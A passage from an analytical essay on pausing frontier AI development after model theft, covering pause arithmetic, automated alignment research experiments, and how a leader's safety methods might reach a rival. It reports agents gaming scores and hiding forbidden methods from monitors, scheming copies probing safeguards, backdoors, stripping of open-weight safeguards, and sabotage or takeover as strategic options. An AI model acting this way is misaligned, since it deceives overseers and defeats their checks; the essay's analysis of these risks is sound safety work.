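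A leader whose model has been stolen keeps a longer head start if progress is slow and needs a lot of chips. Reaching the next level then takes a long time, and a shortage of chips delays the thief by many months. If AI can improve itself quickly on existing hardware, the leader may still be much faster than the thief, but both will reach the next level within weeks.

Every month that safeguards and testing add to the leader's work after the pause (the alignment tax) shortens the usable pause by a month. If they make the work take a quarter longer, six months of work becomes 7.5, and the usable pause shrinks by 1.5 months. Against a thief working at half the leader's speed, 4.5 months of the original 6 remain, and against one at 0.8 of the leader's speed, none remain. The figures of 6, 13 and 24 months fall to about 4.5, 11.5 and 22.5. With D = 1, the loss is about a week. If work done during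 the pause reduced the time safeguards add, it would restore some of the usable pause.

### A thief with very few chips

In one branch of the *AI 2040* scenario, China signs the agreement to slow down and then runs a covert project with very little compute, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million by the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development.

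In the scenario, an open race would produce superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the agreement takes full effect, while the covert project needs until about 2044. When a reader asked why a year's work should take the project more than ten years, a member of the team replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

This allows a rough check on the exponent. If a year's work takes the project 14 years, s is about 1/14. The project has a two-hundredth of the world's research compute, which gives an exponent of 0.5. But the AI Futures Project also says that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement, which gives an exponent of nearly 0.8. The scenario rests on a far more detailed model than s = c^a, so this check shows only that its assumptions correspond to an exponent somewhere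 between the middle of the table's range and a little above its top.

A rival with the same 500,000 chips would have been a serious competitor at the end of 2025, when that was more than half of what OpenAI had for research. By 2029, in the scenario, 500,000 chips are too few to matter much. If the leading companies reach Min-H in the next year or two, a thief could keep up with far fewer chips than it would need at the end of the decade.

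The AI Futures Project is less sure about the number of hidden chips than the branch suggests. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof. Its central estimate, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the branch's figure. At an exponent of 0.5, three times the chips would make the project about 1.7 times as fast. Even so, the team estimates only about a 10% chance that such a project would secretly build AI that matches the top human experts before 2040.

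Stolen weights would improve those odds. In the scenario, inspectors monitor how people use the most capable legal models, which makes it hard for a covert project to use them for its research. A stolen copy on hidden machines would escape that monitoring and let the project start from the leaders' level. This would save the project years of catching up, but it would help comparatively little with advancing further, because the project would still have few chips on which to run the copy and test its ideas.

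### A rival that advances through leaks

In every case so far, the rival makes its own progress while the leader pauses. The "China match" policy in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is meant for a rival that mostly copies the leader.

The formula shows why the leader loses almost nothing by slowing down early in that case. Suppose Min-H is six months of full-speed work away. The rival steals each new model soon after the leader finishes it, but on its own would move at a tenth of the leader's speed. If the leader sprints, it reaches Min-H in six months, and the rival has the model shortly afterwards. If the leader matches the rival's own pace, it reaches Min-H in 60 months, and the rival is no better off at the end than it would have been after the sprint. Slowing down gives the leader 54 more months for safety work, which is D(1/s − 1) with D = 6 months and s = 0.1.

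Matching the rival's pace uses up as much of a company's lead as a pause would, but gradually. Normally the company would rather save its lead for Min-H, when its models do more useful research each month. With a thief in its systems, it cannot save its lead until then, because the next theft wipes it out.

How far this applies to China is hard to tell. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that the United States should therefore regulate its own companies first and then invite China to follow. The accusations of large-scale distillation fit this view. So does China's fairly steady lag of about seven months behind a moving frontier, since a follower that copies stays behind by roughly the time it takes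 to copy. But a follower that does its own research with somewhat fewer chips could also show a steady gap. Only an American slowdown would separate the two explanations. If Chinese models then kept improving at the old rate, they depended less on American progress than Kokotajlo thinks.

The argument weakens once the stolen model can automate AI research. Until then, a rival with few good ideas of its own has to wait for the leader's next model. A stolen Min-H model can supply the ideas it lacks. In the example, the rival's speed would jump from 0.1 to about 0.3 if it had a tenth of the leader's compute and the exponent were 0.5, and D might fall to a month. The leader would have 54 free months before Min-H and about two after it. A leader that kept matching the pace of the rival's earlier, public models would by then be going much too slowly.

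This will happen gradually. Models that fall short of Min-H already speed up research, so each one the rival steals makes it a little less dependent on stealing the next. The leader should expect slowing down to use up more of its lead with each generation, and it will probably notice this change late if the rival keeps its stolen models to itself.

### Stolen methods and repeated thefts

A rival that steals algorithmic secrets along with the weights becomes faster, which raises s. At the pace of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, a thief who has a tenth of the leader's chips and whose methods are a year behind has about a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute. With D = 6 and an exponent of 0.5, the leader could then pause for about 27 months. If the thief also takes the leader's methods, the possible pause falls to 13 months. That loss of about 14 months is larger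 than G, although the thief's own experts or the stolen model might have worked out some of those methods anyway.

Stolen methods shorten G even when no weights are stolen, because the rival needs less time to build its own model. A leader that has lost only its methods still has a shorter G, and it is still faster to the extent that it has more chips.

Each time the thief steals a new model, G resets to the time it takes to copy that model. Under repeated theft, the leader's greater speed therefore gives it no lasting advantage, even if it overtakes the thief after a pause and reaches the next level first.

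For this reason, cutting off an intruder is worth more than any plausible gain in speed. If the leader's security staff close the breach during the pause, the thief keeps the model it has but can't steal the next one and has to develop its own. With a tenth of the leader's compute, D = 6 and an exponent of 0.5, the thief would reach the next level 13 months after a leader that had never paused.

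## How much alignment research models can do in a few months

The value of each month of the usable pause depends on how much alignment research the models get done. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of AI researchers working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. At that rate, a pause of a few months would equal a century or more of human work.

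The real yield will be far lower because experiments take chips and time, and people have to check the results before they rely on them. Running more copies of the model doesn't add people to do this checking. Some of the most important alignment problems also have no quick test, so neither a person nor a model can easily tell whether an idea has worked.

### Why more copies stop helping

Each small experiment would use little of a leading company's compute. With half of the research chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a company could run about 320 million chip-hours of alignment experiments a month. That is enough for about 100,000 projects of 3,000 chip-hours each, which is more than any staff could keep up with.

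However, running more copies of the model cannot shorten a series of large experiments in which each builds on the last. If each experiment means training a big model for three weeks, only five fit in a four-month pause.

For work made up of small experiments, checking is likely to be the tightest limit. Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers who finish 100 sound results a month without AI. During the pause they only check what the models produce, which gives the company 2,000 working days of checking a month. Each copy of the model writes up two results a month. Half of these are sound, but nobody knows which half until a person checks them. The table shows how many sound results the company gets each month. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

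| Copies of the model | Results to check each month | Sound results if a check takes half a day | If it takes 2 days | If it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |

If checking a result takes two days, the company gets 500 sound results a month, five times what its staff produced alone. A four-month pause then produces as many results as 20 months of ordinary work. The company needs only 500 copies to reach that rate, and running another 99,500 would not increase output. If a check takes ten days, the models do not speed up the research.

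The company could get past this limit by making checks faster or the models' work better. If nine in ten results were sound instead of half, the same two-day checks would yield 900 sound ones a month. Spare copies could repeat each other's experiments and look for errors, so that people checked only the work that passed. People would need a reason to trust this screening, and testing it would take some of their time.

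Checks also miss some errors. If the staff overlook a tenth of the unsound results in the two-day case, they accept 550 results a month, 50 of them wrong, and later work builds on those 50. A misaligned model might also do the work badly on purpose.

Mathematics gives a recent example of the burden, even though checking is unusually reliable there. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and more corrections followed that month. Many of the results came with formal proofs, which a computer can check, but alignment researchers have nothing comparable for a claim that a model is honest.

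### How much models speed up research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

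OpenAI warns that the rise doesn't measure improvement in the models alone, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may have become better at choosing. Even so, a doubling in seven months is fast, and a company that reaches Min-H will have much better agents than these.

The amount of agent work has grown faster than the pace of research seems to have. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's researchers each had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October. The best outside estimate of the resulting speed is for a different company, Anthropic. METR, an evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

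The estimate is fairly imprecise. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning.

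A small trial points to a similar speed-up between two generations of models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. METR counted only the hours people worked, which would be the scarcest resource in a pause. But a script's running time is among the easiest research results to check.

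A speed-up of about two would turn a four-month pause into eight months of ordinary research. Plan C relies on a much larger speed-up, since even the low end of Larsen's range for Min-H is a factor of five. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so a company may not know how close it is to that level.

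These figures cover AI research in general, and there is little evidence on alignment research by itself. OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The company linked this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, so the increase can't show how much the agents helped.

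OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. They would give up a smaller share of compute than of staff, which suggests that they are already short of chips for experiments.

### Alignment problems with a score

Models have done best on alignment problems where a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic ran two experiments of this kind in 2026.

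In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues chose a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than they are. A weak model labels training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The task is to find a training method that makes the strong model perform as well as if every label had been correct. A method that achieves this scores 1, and one that leaves the strong model no better than the weak model scores 0.

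Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four earlier methods and scored 0.23 on a task that involved judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days. Anthropic reports that the agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

The contest favored the agents. They worked 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people would in seven eight-hour days. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

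The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which is good evidence that it generalizes. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied it badly. The method had done well on small models in a test environment, but it was not usable at full scale without further work.

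The August experiment came closer to what a developer does before releasing a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten common faults, including deception, flattery and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and started again. They usually tried 150 to 220 methods per fault.

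For reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure its success, the best methods closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They closed 82% for deception and only 26% for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The improvements held up on a test the agents had never seen, and nearly all of them also held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

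They also transferred to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. That is encouraging, but the largest of these had 14 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with a leading company's models. In a separate week-long run, agents worked directly on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten faults together.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same tests. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose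 the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

The two experiments gave different results on whether agents need people to suggest research directions. In April, agents made much faster progress when each started with a different direction. In August, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. If the August result holds, people could let the models choose what to pursue during a pause and spend their own time checking the work.

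The trial most relevant to Plan C used a current model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

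A four-month pause is long enough for nearly 50 such attempts in a row. But Sonnet 5 improved the model on the same automated audit that Chen and colleagues used to measure the result, and the audit covered only ten faults. They also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is how a company would normally make the model more capable.

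In the main August experiment, the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden method from the software that approved their plans, but none of these agents reached the top three. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its reward could tamper with the scoring.

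### Research that needs a new idea

Models have done much worse when asked to invent something comparable to good recent research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch compared the results with those of a recent human-made method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen that method.

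Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the previous best. The figure would be 35% on a generous count, but Epoch lowered it because the method made training much slower. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's longer report of the same name.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. This appeared only in passing in Fable 5's write-up and not at all in Sol's. Both also presented existing ideas as new. A person therefore had to review each submission carefully to find out how little it contained, and this use of human time is the problem that matters most during a pause.

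Newer models that apparently remembered the human method from their training did better but still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that models still have difficulty carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

Epoch's and Anthropic's tasks both had a score, so scoring alone does not explain why the agents did so much better in Anthropic's experiments. Two other differences probably matter. Anthropic's agents in August could try a method in half an hour, so they could learn from many failures. They were also compared with people who had only eight hours and no feedback, while Epoch compared its models with a finished research paper. A company that pauses should expect quick progress where trials take little time and nobody has yet searched thoroughly, and slower progress elsewhere.

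Much alignment research has no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each question, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the judges rejected both of the agents' studies because neither had made substantial progress on its question.

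Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different approach harshly. But they are better placed than almost anyone to notice when a polished study has missed the point. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a blog post about the study, points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. Such tests could make models seem ready to automate alignment research well before they are.

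This weakness may not last until Min-H. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra in the cases the company examined, but said that its coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. The researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement, though. If models' ideas improve faster than their judgement, people will have more promising work to check and will need to check it just as much.

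### Whether a fix lasts

Suppose the models find a training method and people confirm that it works on every available test. The company still has to know whether the model will behave well in situations the tests don't cover, because a handoff would put it in many such situations.

Good behaviour sometimes carries over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

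Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Chen and colleagues similarly found that their agents' methods did not carry over when the agents had worked towards a single test, so they used three to five tests for each fault. Automated researchers optimise hard for whatever score they receive, so a company with too few tests could spend its pause producing models that pass them but are no safer.

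In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's view of its own current methods, and it is more discouraging than the results of the August experiment. The two are compatible because the experiment measured ten known faults with tests that somewhat resembled one another, while Lindsey was writing about character across all the situations a model encounters.

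Chen and colleagues give two reasons why such work could become harder as models improve. Some faults will be new or very rare, so agents will have no test to work towards. Others may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so each trial will take days instead of half an hour. Alignment research would still progress but could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

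To shorten the delay, Wen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a full test. They also think designing good tests is replacing proposing and running experiments as the main difficulty. Test design does not need a Min-H model, so a company can do much of it in the preparation phase of Plan C. If its tests are still poor when the pause starts, it will spend part of the pause working out what to measure.

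### A hopeful reading and a matter of time

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of doing so, though he describes many ways to fail. Much of his argument depends on how easily people can evaluate different types of work. They can judge fairly well whether a score has gone up or an experiment supports its conclusion, but they are much worse at judging conceptual work, such as an argument about how a system far smarter than people would behave. Human experts in alignment still disagree about much of this conceptual work.

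Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental work first and use the results to make the rest easier. Agents could run many experiments on how to supervise models, how to detect deception and how training carries over to new situations. People would then have better reasons to trust a model's conceptual work, even where they could not check every step. They might eventually trust such models about as much as they trust leading human experts, who also make claims that others cannot fully verify.

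The Anthropic experiments support the first step of this plan, since models can already search for fixes to known faults for a few dollars an hour. There is much less evidence for the next step, which is moving from experiments that people can judge to conclusions they cannot. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed on questions that experts could judge, although they were considerably weaker than a Min-H model would be.

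Kokotajlo thinks the alignment problem is probably solvable, but not in three months. He and Carlsmith could both be right, because Carlsmith mainly addresses whether automating alignment research can work at all, and counts a shortage of time among the ways it could fail.

How much their views matter for Plan C depends on how much work remains, which nobody knows. If it would take today's researchers five years, they would have to work 20 times as fast to finish in three months, or 15 times as fast to finish in four. At the fivefold speed of the checking example they would need a year, and at the speed METR estimated for Anthropic, more than two and a half years. If some experiments have to run in sequence, even speeding up everything else twentyfold would not be enough to finish in three months.

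Kokotajlo therefore seems right about the time needed for a full solution, unless models also become good at checking their own research. A pause of three or four months could still do a lot of good, because the company could reduce the faults it knows about, test its safeguards much more thoroughly and find some faults it had missed. It would probably resume with a safer model, but without strong evidence that the model's successors would also be safe.

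The first month will probably produce less than later ones, because staff have to learn how to direct and check thousands of agents. A company that had already practised on a smaller scale would lose less of its pause to learning this. After that, the easiest problems will run out, so a longer pause may not produce proportionally more progress.

### When alignment research makes models more capable

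Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has raised the worry that automated alignment work also advances capabilities. If so, a company that stops capability research for four months may still find better ways to build powerful models during the pause.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is a good example of alignment research that could also advance capabilities. A method that lets a strong model learn well from a weak one's mistakes would help people supervise AI smarter than they are, and it would also help a developer train more capable models wherever correct answers are scarce. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let automated researchers work on problems that have no score, and many of those problems concern capabilities.

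The tools that agents use for alignment research can also be used for capability research. A team of agents that proposes methods, runs them and compares scores can work towards almost any benchmark. A model that forecasts which experiments will succeed would save computing power in capability research too. Other work, such as deception tests or monitoring that catches an agent cheating, helps capability research less, although better monitoring may let a company give its agents more work.

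A company could therefore favour research that helps safety much more than capabilities, and keep other results from its capability teams until it had decided what to do with them. This separation would be hard to enforce if the same people and models later returned to capability work.

Whether the spillover hurts the leader in the race depends on who gets it. Suppose the next level is six months of work away for the leader, and the thief is half as fast. The thief needs twelve months, so the leader can pause for six without falling behind. If the leader's alignment research happens to cut the remaining work to five months and the thief learns nothing of it, the leader can pause for seven. If the thief has continuing access and gets the same benefit, it needs only ten months, and the leader can pause for only five. In both cases the next level is a month closer once the leader resumes, which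 leaves less time to find out whether the alignment work was any good.

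## What the leader's alignment results do about the rival's copy

Suppose the pause succeeds, and after four months the leader has a training method that makes its model reliably honest and that it can also use on its next model. The rival's copy hasn't changed. The leader's results can protect people from that copy only if the rival adopts them, or if the leader's own aligned systems can stop the rival or limit the damage.

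### What is in the copy

Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that a company running a model on its own servers can update, restrict or withdraw it after release, and can see who is using it and for what. The leader can't do any of this with a stolen copy.

If the theft happens on the first day of a pause at Min-H, the rival's copy will have only the alignment training the model had received by then. The leader does much of its alignment work during the pause, so the copy will lack that work.

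The rival can undo some of that training. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as someone who has stolen a model. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers from the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that it had recently become far easier. Hadley thinks people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that releasing one may therefore be irreversible.

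A leading company's secret model would probably be no harder to alter, because its developer expects to keep the weights and so has less reason to build safeguards that survive retraining. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes early research on making safeguards more tamper-proof by filtering out certain content. But filtering works by limiting what a model knows, and a model that does AI research must know a lot about AI.

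These tests mostly show that people can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. They show much less about its aims. A model that refuses nothing may still be honest with its owners, and a model with hidden aims may keep them through retraining meant to change something else.

### Flaws that both sides share

If the model was already scheming when the rival stole it, the leader may discover this during the pause, but the rival may not check for it. Unlike a model that escapes on its own, the rival's copy has a data centre to run on, perhaps without any monitoring. If the rival lets it help build the next model, it could pass its aims on to that model.

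The copies might also help each other. Greenblatt and Larsen point out that a scheming model's strategy depends partly on whether its copies care about one another's aims. If they do, the rival's unmonitored copy has a reason to look for weaknesses in the leader's safeguards.

The rival could remove some flaws by accident. The roadmap mentions that training a new model on an old one's outputs seems to remove many backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted. The rival's next model could therefore lose a secret loyalty that an intruder planted. This is less likely to help against a model that developed its own aims, because that model would be writing the training data.

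If the leader's audits find that its model deceives supervisors in certain situations, the unaltered copy almost certainly does the same. The leader could publish a warning, and even a careless rival would want to know that its stolen model was deceiving it. But the rival can also use its copy to learn about the leader's model. It can look for inputs that make the copy misbehave and try them on the leader's systems, where they may work until the leader retrains or replaces the model.

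### The four outcomes after handoff

The roadmap lists four ways to prevent a misaligned superintelligence once the leader has handed off to aligned systems. They are meant for a leader that knows who its competitors are and still has some of its lead.

In the most peaceful outcome, the leader finds an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable, and shares it with its competitors. If the method takes few enough resources, they use it, and many developers end up with aligned superintelligence. This works even if the rival is level with the leader, and the leader doesn't need to know who the rival is, since it can publish the method.

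If the method has a high alignment tax, the roadmap expects developers that are racing hard to reject it and, very probably, to lose control of their systems. The leader's systems might then try to outrun every competitor. They can try this without knowing who the competitors are, but against a rival with the same model they start with little advantage except compute, and the alignment tax uses up part of that. The roadmap warns that with a high tax, even a leader that starts ahead could lose. For example, the leader's systems might win the race in software and then lose one in nanotechnology to a rival that takes fewer precautions. If the rival is unknown, the leader also can't tell how much caution it can take without falling behind.

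Regulation could stop the rival instead. A government might ban everyone but the leader from building advanced AI, or require all developers to use the expensive method so that nobody gains by skipping it. Such a law can cover a company that nobody suspects of theft, but officials can't punish the thief until they find it. If the thief is an American company, the American government could at least inspect it. If the thief is in China, enforcement depends on the Chinese government. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2025 report cited in *Local detours on a narrow path*, describes Chinese enforcement of AI rules as "selective and uneven".

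Governments could get around part of this problem by tracking chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, partly from chip makers' sales records (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*). Inspectors could then check how developers use the chips without first having to suspect a particular developer. But this requires the agreement that Plan C is meant to do without. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy in which the United States would prepare for such an agreement now by improving its knowledge of computing power at home and abroad and developing ways to verify a deal.

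Sabotage is the most aggressive outcome on the list. The leader could hack its competitors or plant secret loyalties in their AI systems and, at the extreme, take over the world. For anything short of a takeover, it needs to know whom to attack. A leader that guessed wrong could cripple an innocent company or provoke a nuclear-armed state while the real thief carried on. Even if the leader found the right target, the rival could use an equally capable model to defend itself and strike back.

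### Publishing the method

That leaves publication as the main way to reach an unknown rival, and a published method is easier to apply if the rival stole the leader's model. Wen and colleagues found that a method that works on one model may fail on another, but the thief has the same model the leader developed its fix for. The best fix in Chen and colleagues' trial on Opus 4.8 was a small set of training examples. If the leader published a set like that for the stolen model, the thief could apply it with little effort.

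The leader could even publish its changes to the weights, in a file that would be of little use to anyone without the original model. But a rival that stole the model would have good reason to fear that the leader had hidden sabotage in the file. Training examples are easier to inspect. Both the weight changes and the training examples work less well once the rival has retrained its copy heavily or built a successor, so the leader should publish early in the pause if it can.

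The rival's willingness to use the method depends on how much the method would reduce its chance of reaching superintelligence first and how dangerous it thinks its own model is. Suppose the rival believes it has a 50% chance of getting there first without the method. It values winning with an aligned system at 1, losing to the leader at 0.5, and losing control of its own system at 0. The table shows how far it would let its chance of winning fall to use the method. The figures are invented for illustration.

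| What the rival believes about its own system | Risk without the method | Risk with the method | Lowest chance of winning it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious | 40% | 10% | 12.5% |
| The danger is small | 5% | 1% | about 46% |

A rival that sees little danger will accept almost no delay, even if the true risk is 40%. The leader can try to shorten the delay the method causes or convince the rival that the risk is real. Published evidence of a flaw in the stolen model might be more convincing than any general argument.

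The method must also not make the rival much faster. In the earlier example of alignment research that saved a month of work, publishing the method would shorten the leader's usable pause by two months, because the rival would benefit too.

Alignment methods that appeal to a racing developer usually also help it race. For example, training a model to cheat less on its tasks makes it safer but also a better researcher, and a rival might adopt the method simply because it wants more reliable agents. The leader can most safely publish tests for deception and descriptions of known faults, and has more reason to hold back general training methods.

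### Letting oneself be overtaken

The roadmap also considers a drastic form of sharing that it calls "self-immolation", in which the leader stops making its models more capable and lets competitors overtake it. Since the leader no longer has to protect its lead, it can put all its resources into safety research and preparations for a handoff, then give the results to whichever developer carries out the handoff. The sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that the leader is serious about the danger.

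Greenblatt and Larsen think competitors may well fail to apply the methods they are given, though they admit that a leading company has a selfish reason to believe this. They also think chief executives would insist on staying ahead, so a company is very unlikely to choose this option. Even so, they find it quite plausible that people will one day see it as obviously right.

After a theft, the leader gives up less by choosing this option, because it has already lost much of its lead. But the leader can't hand its results directly to a rival it doesn't know. It could answer a known competitor's questions, help it adapt the methods and check the outcome, while a secret rival would get only what the leader published.

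Once the rival has built a stronger model, the leader also has no comparable model on which to test whether its methods still work. It could then pass on methods that work well only on older models.

### Whether a Chinese developer would use it

The thief could be American or a private buyer elsewhere, but Plan C's supporters discuss China most. Chinese officials and companies paid more attention to loss of control in 2026 than one might expect from the American debate.

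In a July speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi Jinping said China must ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival.

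jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's own view more than a change in policy. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a shorter article published 11 days later, repeats much of the essay's advice but leaves out the warning about human survival. It does call for faster development and open-source sharing of technology for trustworthy AI and for identifying risks. That is encouraging for a leader that hopes a Chinese developer would use its published methods.

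Companies have begun to act as well. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including outside tests of the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Such steps were rare until recently. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

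None of these steps required a developer to stop capability work for months. They suggest that a Chinese company might use a method that takes little time and effort, but they are weak evidence that it would use one that requires such a pause. Thorbecke also writes that Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, although the Party's wish to keep control gives it its own reason to restrain AI. The economics writer Smith (2026) argued in September, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, that someone still had to make China "properly scared".

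Chinese developers may also expect different dangers. jacquesthibs has the impression that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, many Chinese scientists are interested in AI that improves itself but don't picture a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A developer with that view might well use a method that stops its current agents from cheating but see little need for one designed to keep superintelligence aligned.

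Alibaba and Zhipu are exceptions. Johnson (2025) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as calling superintelligence the ultimate goal. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, even though its co-founder Tang Jie says self-improving AI will need international cooperation to be safe.

A published method would probably reach these developers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese translations of several Western essays on AI risk. Some translators removed passages about China. A financial news provider published almost all of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* but left out the paragraph singling out the Communist Party as a threat. Technical instructions contain little that anyone would want to censor, especially if the leader leaves out remarks about beating China.

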